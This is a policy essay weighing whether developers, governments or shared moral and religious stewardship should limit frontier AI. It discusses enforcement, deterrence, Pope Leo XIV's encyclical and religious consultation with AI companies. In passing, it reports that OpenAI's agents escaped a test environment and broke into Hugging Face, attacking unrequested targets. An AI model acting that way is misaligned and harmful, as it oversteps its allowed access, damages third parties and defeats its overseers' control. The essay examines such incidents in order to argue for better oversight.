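# Who should limit frontier AI: shared moral stewardship, governments or developers

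## Who can limit frontier AI, and what makes a limit enforceable

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, translating, drafting contracts and working on problems in biology. Since the highest capability keeps moving, lawmakers need a stand-in they can measure, and several have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The legislators do not seem to have expected that number to last, since they ordered a state department to reconsider the definition every year, starting no later than January 2027.

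Very few companies build frontier AI models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the five developers that speak up most about regulation: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five are American. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them, and Europe's only serious contender is the French company Mistral, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

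Limits on a frontier model can apply at four stages: training, internal use, release and use after release. Microsoft, for example, has proposed that a public body license the data centres where training takes place. During internal use, only the developer's own staff and software agents work with the model. Under SB 53, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Release gives outsiders access, and Google has proposed that developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body before they release a significantly more capable model. After release, limits can cover who may have the model and what they may do with it.

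A limit on one stage of AI development can leave other stages unrestricted. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit only release, and would do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

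### Three positions

Those who trust developers to set the limits point out that developers decide how carefully to train a model, which safeguards to fit and whether to hold it back, and that the risk depends on these choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, wins recruits and customers by it, and so pushes its competitors to copy it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also sets out the argument that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee, and that a law that takes Congress several years may arrive long after the models it describes are gone. He now thinks this argument no longer suffices. The view that developers should set the limits also has sympathy outside the industry. *The Joint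 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the voluntary path that the White House and several developers laid out that autumn in many ways a positive step.

Defenders of government limits reply that knowing most about a risk gives nobody the right to impose it on other people. On this view, a government has the better claim to set limits because voters can remove it and courts can overrule it. In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomes the industry's wish to slow down but argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, likewise wants some assurance that AI companies will decide in the public interest. California's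 legislators had a more practical reason. They acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, which are policies tying dangerous capabilities to safeguards, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, so they made reporting compulsory.

One argument for shared stewardship is that frontier AI affects people whom neither its developers nor their home governments represent. Stewardship is responsibility for something held in trust for others, including people not yet born, and shared stewardship spreads that responsibility over developers, states, religious communities and civil society. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of May 2026 makes the fullest religious case. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, makes a secular case in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026).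 She objects to heads of state and technology executives settling the matter between themselves, and points to aviation, where governments set up one agency in 1944 in place of a patchwork of national rules. The complaint is strongest for poorer countries, whose citizens have no vote on American AI law, however strict it is. Most African states only consume frontier models, yet they may bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost work, according to *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) in the South African Mail & Guardian.

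Few people hold only one of these positions. The *Mail & Guardian* article cites the encyclical and also calls for internationally verified standards. Amodei, the best-known advocate of the Race to the Top, also wants a government body that can block or reverse a release, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. Microsoft has asked for licensing. By contrast, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and warns that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. So nearly everyone accepts that developers will write some rules and governments will write others. They disagree about who should make the final decision when a developer wants to go ahead and somebody else objects.

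### Entitlement and power

Public debate tends to confuse being entitled to limit frontier AI with having the power to do so. A body is entitled to set a limit if it has a good claim to do so, whether from law, from consent or from speaking for those at risk. It has power if it can make a developer comply. A body can have one without the other, as events in the spring and summer of 2026 showed unusually clearly.

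From 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties began a year later, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Until then, it could only ask providers to cooperate. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials were due in San Francisco in late May 2026 to request access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. A Commission spokesperson promised only that the EU would secure access from August, if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

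On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off worldwide. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear, while Bloomberg Law, in *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), called this use of export law unprecedented. A Harvard Law Review blog essay noted that one rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreigners in general. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a statutory process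 that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department relaxed its controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. The US government had the means to enforce its controls, though lawyers were still arguing about the statute behind them. The EU had a statute but no means of using it. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no effective access to Mythos, according to *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (MLex, 2026).

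### Five tests of credible enforcement

Enforcement is credible when a developer expects it to detect a breach and to make the breach cost more than it gains. Whether a given arrangement comes up to that depends on five things:

1. Information: the enforcer learns of breaches, and early enough to act.
2. Authority: it can demand compliance and need not merely request it.
3. Sanction: a breach costs the developer something that hurts.
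4. Independence: the enforcer does not depend on the developer it restrains.
5. Reach: the limit binds everyone whose breach would matter.

Information is probably the hardest to secure, because most of the evidence lies inside the company. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The EU has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Both schemes depend on somebody inside noticing a breach and choosing to report it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes the more intrusive step of having outside evaluators work within the company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors work among the staff at some banks. Someone also has to review the information. According to Lawfare's *How Much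 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain found the projected staff and budget of the EU's AI Office inadequate for its task and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. California's act requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it lets them decide most of the framework's content and gives no official the power to stop a release. The Accord, the voluntary one-page commitment that developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, gives no one the authority to demand anything.

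Industry proposals draw the most suspicion over their independence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei asked for a slower race while his own company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rival might therefore doubt a speed limit that the leader designs, though this does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger, and Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes it worse. Ramos asks who selects the evaluators inside companies. Anthropic's answer, in the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, includes assigning assessors at random. Governments are not necessarily independent either. A state that regards its developers as national champions has reasons to be lenient with them, and one that dislikes a particular company has reasons to be too strict with it. This is why Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism written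 into any power to block a model.

An otherwise sound limit can fail if it doesn't cover every developer and every copy of a model. When Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale, CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, observed that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds the same thing. Its article cites a gap of 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard between the best closed model and the best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. Arena ranks models by users' votes, so the figure is a poor guide to dangerous skills. Open-weight models are still a concern, though, because they are harder to withdraw. The Commerce Department could have two models switched off because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled, but neither a government nor a developer can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded.

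### The deterrence condition

A simple inequality ties most of these tests together. A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will respect a limit if

p × S > G

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects a breach and punishes it, S is the cost of the sanction to the developer, and G is what the developer gains by the breach. Suppose that releasing a model without the required tests is worth $100 million, and that the developer puts the chance of detection at 10%. The expected cost is then a tenth of the sanction, so the sanction must exceed $1 billion. If better inspection raises the chance to 20%, anything above $500 million will do. If the chance drops to 1%, the enforcer needs more than $10 billion.

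An enforcer with good information is more likely to detect violations, and authority and willingness to punish make the penalty credible. An enforcer that depends on the developers it oversees is less likely to detect violations or punish them. Each competitor the limit doesn't cover makes compliance more expensive for those it does, which increases the gain from breaking it. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine is at most 0.3% of turnover, which outweighs only gains smaller than that. An order to take a model off the European market could cost a developer much more.

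*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a firm that handles personal data under Indian law. Compliance costs the firm 100 million rupees a year. If the firm doesn't comply, it risks a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion, with an assumed 15% chance that a breach occurs and is detected. The expected loss is 525 million rupees, about five times the saving, and complying would be cheaper on average at any chance above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. This holds only partly for frontier AI. The Indian penalty is 25 times the cost of complying, whereas a developer that holds back a leading model may give up far more than the cost of some audits. Karpf mentions a potential market of $30 trillion in Anthropic's plans for its share sale. The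 size of the penalty matters again when the potential gains are anything like that large.

The inequality also leaves out reputation and conscience. Reputation is easier to add, since it can be counted as part of S, as in the Indian example. It can work without a regulator. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in that practice. Conscience does not fit into the inequality. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and a company that means this would stop even if p were zero. Outsiders cannot check such a promise in advance, and it does not bind competitors who never made it.

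Deterrence also requires someone who weighs the penalty before acting. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyses rules that work through expected penalties, and acknowledges that they do not physically prevent a release and that they assume rational providers. In the July break-in, by Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. No executive had decided on those attacks by comparing p × S with G. The threat of a penalty cannot deter an accident, though it can make a company more careful beforehand.

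Verification that deters cheating may still be too weak when the harm is irreversible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back their AI development, each of which might cheat in secret. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and a cheating country needs w months to get ahead, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). When w is 12, about 0.032 findings a month, or a 32% chance of detection, is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But a country that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 0.25 findings a month, roughly eight times as many. In the model, however, neither country will join if the burden of verification outweighs its gains from cooperating. The parties may therefore never agree to enough verification to guard against irreversible harm.

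## The argument for shared moral and religious stewardship

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, writes for Catholics, other Christians and all people of goodwill. He signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, with which modern Catholic social teaching began, and he released it on 25 May. It runs to more than 40,000 words, many of them about schools, jobs, truth and war. The argument about who should govern AI sits mostly in paragraphs 59 to 72 and 105 to 111. Put in order, it goes like this:

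1. Every person has a dignity that no human power can cancel. The social conditions in which people flourish are therefore a common good, and public authorities have a duty to protect it (59–64).
2. The earth's goods are for everyone, and they now include algorithms, platforms and data (65–67).
3. Higher bodies should support lower ones and leave them the decisions they can make themselves (68–70).
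4. In digital life the highest body is no longer the state. It is a handful of technology companies (71).
5. Those companies may therefore not set the terms alone. States and international institutions must secure fair rules and a voice for everyone else (72).
6. A voice is worth little unless somebody has to answer for each decision, and that takes law and independent oversight (105–106).
7. Building good values into the models does not remove the need, because a few people would still have chosen the values (107).

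Leo bases human dignity on the belief that God made every person in his own image (50). People can also believe in equal dignity for other reasons, and most of the argument that follows needs no further theology. The exception is his claim about the earth's goods, which he derives from God's gift.

### Common good and common property

Leo takes his definition of the common good from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. It is the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their fulfilment more fully and easily (60). He calls it an illusion that these conditions appear by themselves when everybody pursues their own progress (61). If he is right, Amodei's Race to the Top cannot create these conditions alone, since nothing in it protects a safeguard that loses a company recruits or customers. Leo therefore gives public authorities the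 task of balancing particular interests against justice (63). He also asks for more effective international institutions, since part of this good is global (64).

The older doctrine of the "universal destination of goods" holds that God gave the earth to the whole human race, so every person, now and in the future, has a right to use its goods. Private property is a legitimate way to manage these goods, but it ranks below their purpose of serving everyone (66). In paragraph 67, Leo extends the doctrine to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. He argues that when a few owners hold these without sharing them adequately, the gap between the included and the excluded widens. The letter comes closest to stewardship in the strict sense in paragraph 76, where Leo applies the idea to people not yet born and writes that one generation can preserve or exploit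 the "digital ecosystem", much as it can the natural environment.

Leo's extension of the argument from soil to software needs more support than he gives it, because nobody made the soil, whereas companies have spent billions of dollars making models. In paragraph 108 he partly answers this by pointing out that data is the product of many contributors, which gives them some claim on what others make from it. That answer works better for data than for chips or for training methods that a company's own engineers invented. Global Catholic's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a mostly admiring commentary, asks what the universal destination of a proprietary algorithm would mean in practice and notes that Leo does not specify what form the sharing should take.

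The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, asks in *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?* whether Leo is recommending open source. If he were, this premise would conflict with the rest of his argument. An open-weight release shares a model about as widely as possible, but no community or state could later reverse the decision. Leo asks in the same paragraph for rules on how people use new technologies, so he probably has shared benefits and shared decisions in mind more than free downloads. Either way, the doctrine supports a claim to share in the benefits of AI much better than it supports anyone's claim to stop a release, for which he needs subsidiarity.

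### Subsidiarity, from 1931 to the AI companies

Pius XI (1931) gave the principle of subsidiarity its classic form in *Quadragesimo Anno*, written during the Depression. He wrote that it is unjust to assign to a larger and higher association what smaller and subordinate ones can do, since social activity exists to help the members of society and never to absorb them (79). He was worried about the state because the old associations had withered, leaving only individuals and a government that had taken over all the associations' burdens (78). He later described a new system of state-recognised syndicates, plainly Mussolini's, and reported the fear that the state was substituting itself for free activity (95).

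Pius did not want a weak state, however. He thought that giving up lesser matters would free it to do what only it can do, which he lists as "directing, watching, urging, restraining" (80). He also worried about private power, writing that an "economic dictatorship" had recently displaced free competition and that this power "cannot curb and rule itself" (88). The Jesuit writer Kammer (2013), in *Catholic Social Thought (CST) and Subsidiarity*, bases the principle of subsidiarity on human dignity, arguing that people are most truly human when they make decisions as close as possible to those affected.

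In paragraph 71, Leo writes that the major economic and technological actors are the highest level in the digital revolution because they define the conditions of access, the rules of visibility and even people's economic opportunities. He says they must not settle these things in "an opaque and unilateral manner", and he calls for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and avenues of recourse. A principle that once protected families and charities from government ministries now gives those ministries a reason to act, since paragraph 72 calls for state rules to ensure that lower bodies such as schools, universities, religious institutions and associations are heard.

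*Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes the talk of monopolies. The article argues that Amazon and AMD are in a position to compete with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that concentration also reflects economies of scale and the need to recover large research costs. These points could all be true without undermining Leo's premise, because five firms can compete fiercely for customers while the public has no say in what any of them trains.

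The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 fits Leo's argument less well, because the company was evidently not the highest level in that case. *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, attributes control of data and computing power to a small number of private and state actors, which seems more accurate. A user in Nairobi or London has both an American company and the American government above them. Leo's principle still works if "the highest level" means whoever actually decides, and it then restrains the US government as well as the developers.

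Subsidiarity also leaves some decisions to higher bodies. Pius reserved for smaller bodies what they are able to do, and no parish, school or town can test whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon. Limits on training and release therefore belong with national or international bodies, while a school can decide whether its pupils use a chatbot. Leo does not draw this distinction, though his mention of "transnational institutions" in paragraph 72 leaves room for it. It would be better if he did, because otherwise almost anyone can claim the principle. A developer, for example, could present itself as the competent lower body and the government as the intruder.

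### Law, and what Leo asks beyond it

Leo's case for moral stewardship relies on legislation as well as conscience, and he calls adequate regulatory tools necessary (5). In paragraph 105 he wants responsibility to be clear at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions. He defines accountability as being able to identify who must explain a decision, justify it, monitor it and, where necessary, remedy the harm. Invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and in paragraph 106 he calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and a political system that does its job. He also defends a slower pace at times, on the grounds that technology grows faster than the norms and institutions that should govern it.

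He also does not want the Church to take on the state's powers, since it "does not claim to assume the functions belonging to the State" (21). *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, records that when he presented the letter he said he was not offering technical answers either.

On 30 October Leo returned to the subject before a meeting of AI researchers at the Vatican. He told them that many of the ethical principles were already known and that effective international institutions were now needed to put them into practice, according to NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026). His own encyclical does not meet that need. It explains who should help to discover a breach, but it names no new agency, no threshold of training compute and no penalty. An encyclical is perhaps the wrong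 place to set penalties, but the omission limits what the argument can prove. If the argument succeeds, it shows who is entitled to take part in the decision, but states keep the power to enforce it.

Leo's requests beyond regulation begin with alignment, the effort to make a model act on the values its makers intend. He approves of the effort (198) but objects to stopping there, because those who control AI would impose their own moral vision, which would become the "invisible infrastructure" of these systems (107). If a developer succeeded completely, its model would never lie, never help a poisoner, and give kind and sensible advice to several hundred million people. But a small staff would still have decided what counts as sensible advice about, for example, dying or bringing up children, and the users would have had no part in the decision.

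Leo therefore wants the ethical frameworks to be open to discussion and subject to shared standards of social justice. In paragraph 108 he bases oversight on participation, and Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?* reads him as calling for democratic decisions about technology. In paragraph 109 he asks for more than most consultation exercises offer. He thinks communities should be able to make choices and corrections themselves, not just inspect the results after others have set the standards. Citizens' assemblies and the theory of commons suggest ways to organise this.

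Leo's demand to "disarm" AI (110) covers more than weapons. He wants to free the technology from a race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets, driven by the pursuit of commercial or geopolitical dominance, and to discredit the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". But he offers little advice on how to end the race. A developer or country that slows down alone may lose, and apart from calling for an international framework to curb the arms race (200), Leo does not explain who should move first or how rivals could check on each other. Global Catholic also criticizes him for treating the technology world as one bloc, although some people in Silicon Valley work on AI safety for reasons similar to his.

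He does speak to such people in paragraph 111. He writes that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation and that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity, so developers owe transparency and care to the communities their work affects. Paragraph 209 warns researchers that if they look only at their own sector, they may end up helping projects that lead to violence or domination. Law is a poor tool for this because an engineer who notices that a safety test is too easy, and speaks up, acts before any regulator could know to ask. At least one developer has welcomed the complementary demand for outside control. Fox 5 DC's *Pope calls for strong AI regulations in new manifesto* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah called external checks fundamental.

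Some of Leo's requests to companies are concrete. He wants verifiable measures to protect jobs and retrain workers whenever an employer introduces AI (156). He also wants technology firms to open their supply chains to scrutiny, so that nobody gains an advantage from hidden forced labour (179).

### Trusteeship in other traditions

Catholics and others believe that people hold the world in trust, and some non-Catholic versions of the idea are more precise about a trustee's duties.

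The Qur'an has two terms for stewardship. *Amanah* means a trust, in the sense of something given for safekeeping. In sura 33, verse 72, God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it out of fear. Humankind accepts it, and the verse calls humankind unjust and ignorant. *Khalifah* appears in sura 2, verse 30, where God tells the angels that he will place a khalifah on earth, and they ask whether he will put someone there who will cause corruption and shed blood. Modern Muslim writers often translate the word as "vicegerent", meaning God's deputy. Classical commentators also read it as "successor", so the word alone does not settle how much authority human beings have. Neither verse presents humans as well suited to the role, so neither supports the argument that developers are fit to look after a powerful system because they can build it.

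Other Islamic texts set out duties that come with the trust. Sura 4, verse 58, commands people to return trusts to those entitled to them and to judge justly between people. A well-known saying of Muhammad, in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, holds that everyone is a shepherd who answers for a flock, as a ruler answers for the people and a servant for the master's property. This resembles Leo's image of the rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which every family has its own stretch of wall (8, 13), but the saying makes a particular person answerable for each charge.

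Jewish law is even more precise. Leviticus 25:23 forbids the permanent sale of land because the land is God's and the Israelites are only temporary residents on it. The Mishnah, a rabbinic law code from about the year 200, sets out the liability of four kinds of people who keep another person's property (Bava Metzia 7:8). An unpaid keeper can clear himself by an oath. A paid keeper or a renter must make good a theft or loss, but not an unavoidable accident. A borrower, who gets all the benefit and pays nothing, must make good even an accident. Liability therefore rises with the keeper's benefit. Applied to AI, though the analogy is a stretch, this rule would make a developer that profits from other people's writing answer for more than a university lab that studies the same data for no gain.

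The nearest secular counterpart is the public trust doctrine, which goes back to Roman law's treatment of the air, running water, the sea and its shores as common to all. In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave a railroad company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan along Chicago's harbour, but it revoked the grant four years later. The US Supreme Court upheld the revocation in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), ruling that the state held the lakebed in trust for the public and could not give away control of it wholesale. In 1983 California's Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the streams that feed Mono Lake. It ruled that the state had a continuing duty to reconsider water rights it had granted to Los Angeles decades earlier, and that members of the public could sue over it.

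This supplies a named trustee and beneficiaries who can sue, both of which Leo's account lacks. It also lets the trustee reopen an old permission when the harm becomes clear, which would be useful with models whose dangers emerge after release. But the doctrine covers things like water and shorelines, which, unlike frontier models, existed before anyone owned them. The analogy fits the common stock of human writing that developers train on better than it fits the finished model. And because the doctrine makes the state the trustee, it helps only people whose state has some power over the developer.

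### Disagreement among believers

Traditions that agree about trusteeship can still disagree about what the trustee should do. Leo expects this. He describes Catholic social teaching as a process of shared discernment rather than a handbook of norms (27), and he recalls Paul VI's view that no single response will suit every country (26). Paragraph 62 claims only that people with different convictions can find some basic agreements on which to go forward. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which he praises in paragraph 54, is a precedent. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in the discussions around it, described advocates of opposed ideologies who said they agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

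The reply from basic agreements works well for limits on what models can do, but much less well for the morality they express. No major religion teaches that a private person should be able to make a plague at home, so limits on the most dangerous capabilities should not divide believers much. They disagree more about the values a model should have. Leo counts abortion among the gravest wrongs (55), whereas the Mishnah requires ending a pregnancy when labour threatens the mother's life, because her life comes first (Ohalot 7:6). A council of religious stewards would split at once over how a chatbot should advise a pregnant woman, yet these are the questions that paragraph 107 would open to shared decision.

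Leo also gives other religions a small role. He says the Church should speak out together with other Christians and believers of other faiths (27), and that dialogue between religions serves peace (223). But he doesn't explain in either passage how an imam or a rabbi would share in a decision about AI, or what would happen if they disagreed with a bishop.

### Reasons for people who do not believe

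A law on AI also binds people who have no religion, and they can fairly ask why a pope's premises should count. The best-known philosophical version of this objection is in John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls argued that when officials, judges and candidates for office deal with fundamental political questions, they owe citizens reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably accept. The claim that God gave the earth to everyone does not meet that standard.

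Rawls relaxed the rule in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). People may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they offer proper political reasons that are sufficient for the same conclusion. He mentions Catholic views of the common good and solidarity as a possible form of public reason, so long as their supporters express them in political values. Jürgen Habermas's *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) instead lets believers speak as believers in ordinary public debate, but requires parliaments, courts and ministries to act only on reasons in a language that everyone can follow. Secular citizens have to help translate religious arguments into that language, and should be ready to learn something in the process. One of his examples of a successful translation is the biblical idea that God made human beings in his image, which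 became the idea that all people have equal dignity. Leo's argument starts from the same idea.

Most of the argument can be restated without a premise about God. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse uses accountability and rights where Leo uses subsidiarity, and concludes that both diagnose the same institutional failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, by David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, treats the encyclical as an update of corporate social responsibility, in line with the principles on business and human rights that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The universal destination of goods is weakened most, because without the divine gift it becomes a claim about fair distribution, which people will contest along the usual political lines.

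Leo would probably not think the translation complete. He warns in paragraph 56 that rights lose their foundation when people stop looking for what justifies them, and he holds that reason can find universal values in human nature. Many philosophers doubt that it can. But legislators need not wait for that question to be settled, since a duty to report safety incidents does not depend on the answer.

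The objection is also a problem for developers. Rawls was writing about political power and did not ask private companies to justify their morals to everyone. But a company whose model advises a large part of the population, or helps decide who gets a loan, applies its moral views to people who never accepted them. Paragraph 107 calls for open discussion and shared standards, which comes close to a public-reason argument against such a company. If Pope Leo makes that argument, he has to accept the same terms himself. He seems to do so in paragraph 25, where he repeats that the Church claims no monopoly on truth.

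### Shared responsibility and blame

When everyone is responsible for something, each person can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. A frontier model involves many people, from those who collect the data to those who train, test, sell and deploy the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, someone could have tried to blame the agents. Leo rejects that excuse. He told the October meeting that giving AI systems legal personhood would risk obscuring human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*.

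He does not accept shared responsibility as an excuse for the people involved. In paragraph 212 he writes that everyone has some responsibility, but that those who govern, invest, lead institutions or do research have more power to make a difference. He is stricter about weapons, and in paragraph 199 he demands a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, in which the people who design, train, authorise and use a system all answer for their own decisions. He is writing about war there, but nothing in the reasoning limits it to war. Courts have long had ways to handle several wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of them, so extra responsible parties give the victim more people to sue. The wrongdoers then divide the cost among themselves.

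So the objection fails as a point about blame, but it has more force as a point about decisions made beforehand. Suppose a developer wants to release a model, the ministry hesitates, the trade unions are opposed and the churches disagree with one another. Duties at every stage require each of them to act conscientiously but do not settle whose view prevails. Five months after the encyclical appeared, the October meeting still had on its agenda how to turn ethical principles into concrete rules and institutional guarantees, according to *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

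Leo uses the rebuilding of Jerusalem as a parable, stressing that Nehemiah, who led the work, imposed nothing from above and gave each family its part of the wall. But Nehemiah was also the Persian king's governor in Judah, and in the biblical book he arrives with royal letters, army officers and cavalry.

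## What religious engagement with AI companies has changed

Religious bodies cannot license a model or fine its developer, so they can affect frontier AI only through people who have a say over it: the staff who write down a model's values, the executives who sign public commitments, lawmakers, shareholders, and engineers who might refuse a piece of work. Between 2020 and December 2026, their efforts produced a widely signed declaration, many meetings, one interesting experiment and some lost shareholder votes. There is no public record of a developer training, releasing or withholding a model differently because of these efforts.

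Religious engagement may have changed company decisions without leaving a public record. According to an Associated Press report in The Indian Express, the companies are notoriously opaque, and it is unclear how far they turn religious advice into action. If a manager delayed a release by a week after talking with a rabbi, nobody outside would know. But the best-known limits of 2026 have other explanations. Anthropic kept Mythos from general sale because of its hacking ability, and switched off two models in June because the Commerce Department ordered it to. Many religious leaders would applaud Anthropic's restrictions on using its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but according to the same report, the company's courtship of faith leaders came after its dispute with the Pentagon over those restrictions.

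### Advice on a model's values

Anthropic has been the most open about taking religious advice. It shapes the behaviour of its model, Claude, with a 29,000-word "constitution", according to Business Report (2026), and asked people from different fields and traditions to comment on the values in it. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the company has since talked with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, but does not list the groups. Anthropic hopes the talks might inform the text of the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. Any of these would be real influence, since a change to Claude's values affects everyone who uses it. But the announcement mentions no passage that Anthropic added or reworded at a religious adviser's suggestion.

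One reported result came from a session with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character. The discussion kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. A mentor, for example, can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to under pressure to act against one's own values. To see whether a model could use something similar, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude called it right before consequential actions, often noting a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision loop, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

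This is more than most consultations yield, but Anthropic published no figures on the tool's effect and did not say whether any released model has it. Its researchers do not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. Testing a tool that paused Claude but returned an empty message would help separate the two. Religion's role is also hard to judge, because the idea came from a discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character.

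Other developers have published less. *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*, another Associated Press report, carried by Business Standard, says that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican and that Microsoft has been energetic in its religious outreach. It also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. It isn't clear how anyone would calculate that average. If one tradition forbids lending at interest and another allows it, there may be no position in between that either would recognise.

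*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026) frankly explains why a developer might want religious critics. Speaking at the Vatican when Leo presented the encyclical, Olah said that every frontier lab works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, and pride and ambition. Sincere people feel these pressures too, so he asked for informed critics who would tell the labs when they fail, and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

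Olah had little to gain by admitting this, which makes it more believable. His admission also suggests that advice alone will not be enough. If commercial pressure influences even people who mean well, it will continue to do so after theologians have advised them. Under the deterrence condition, a critic without powers can deter a developer only through reputation. Olah most wanted the Church's voice on the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models. He did not ask it to help decide when a company should hold a model back.

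### Common principles

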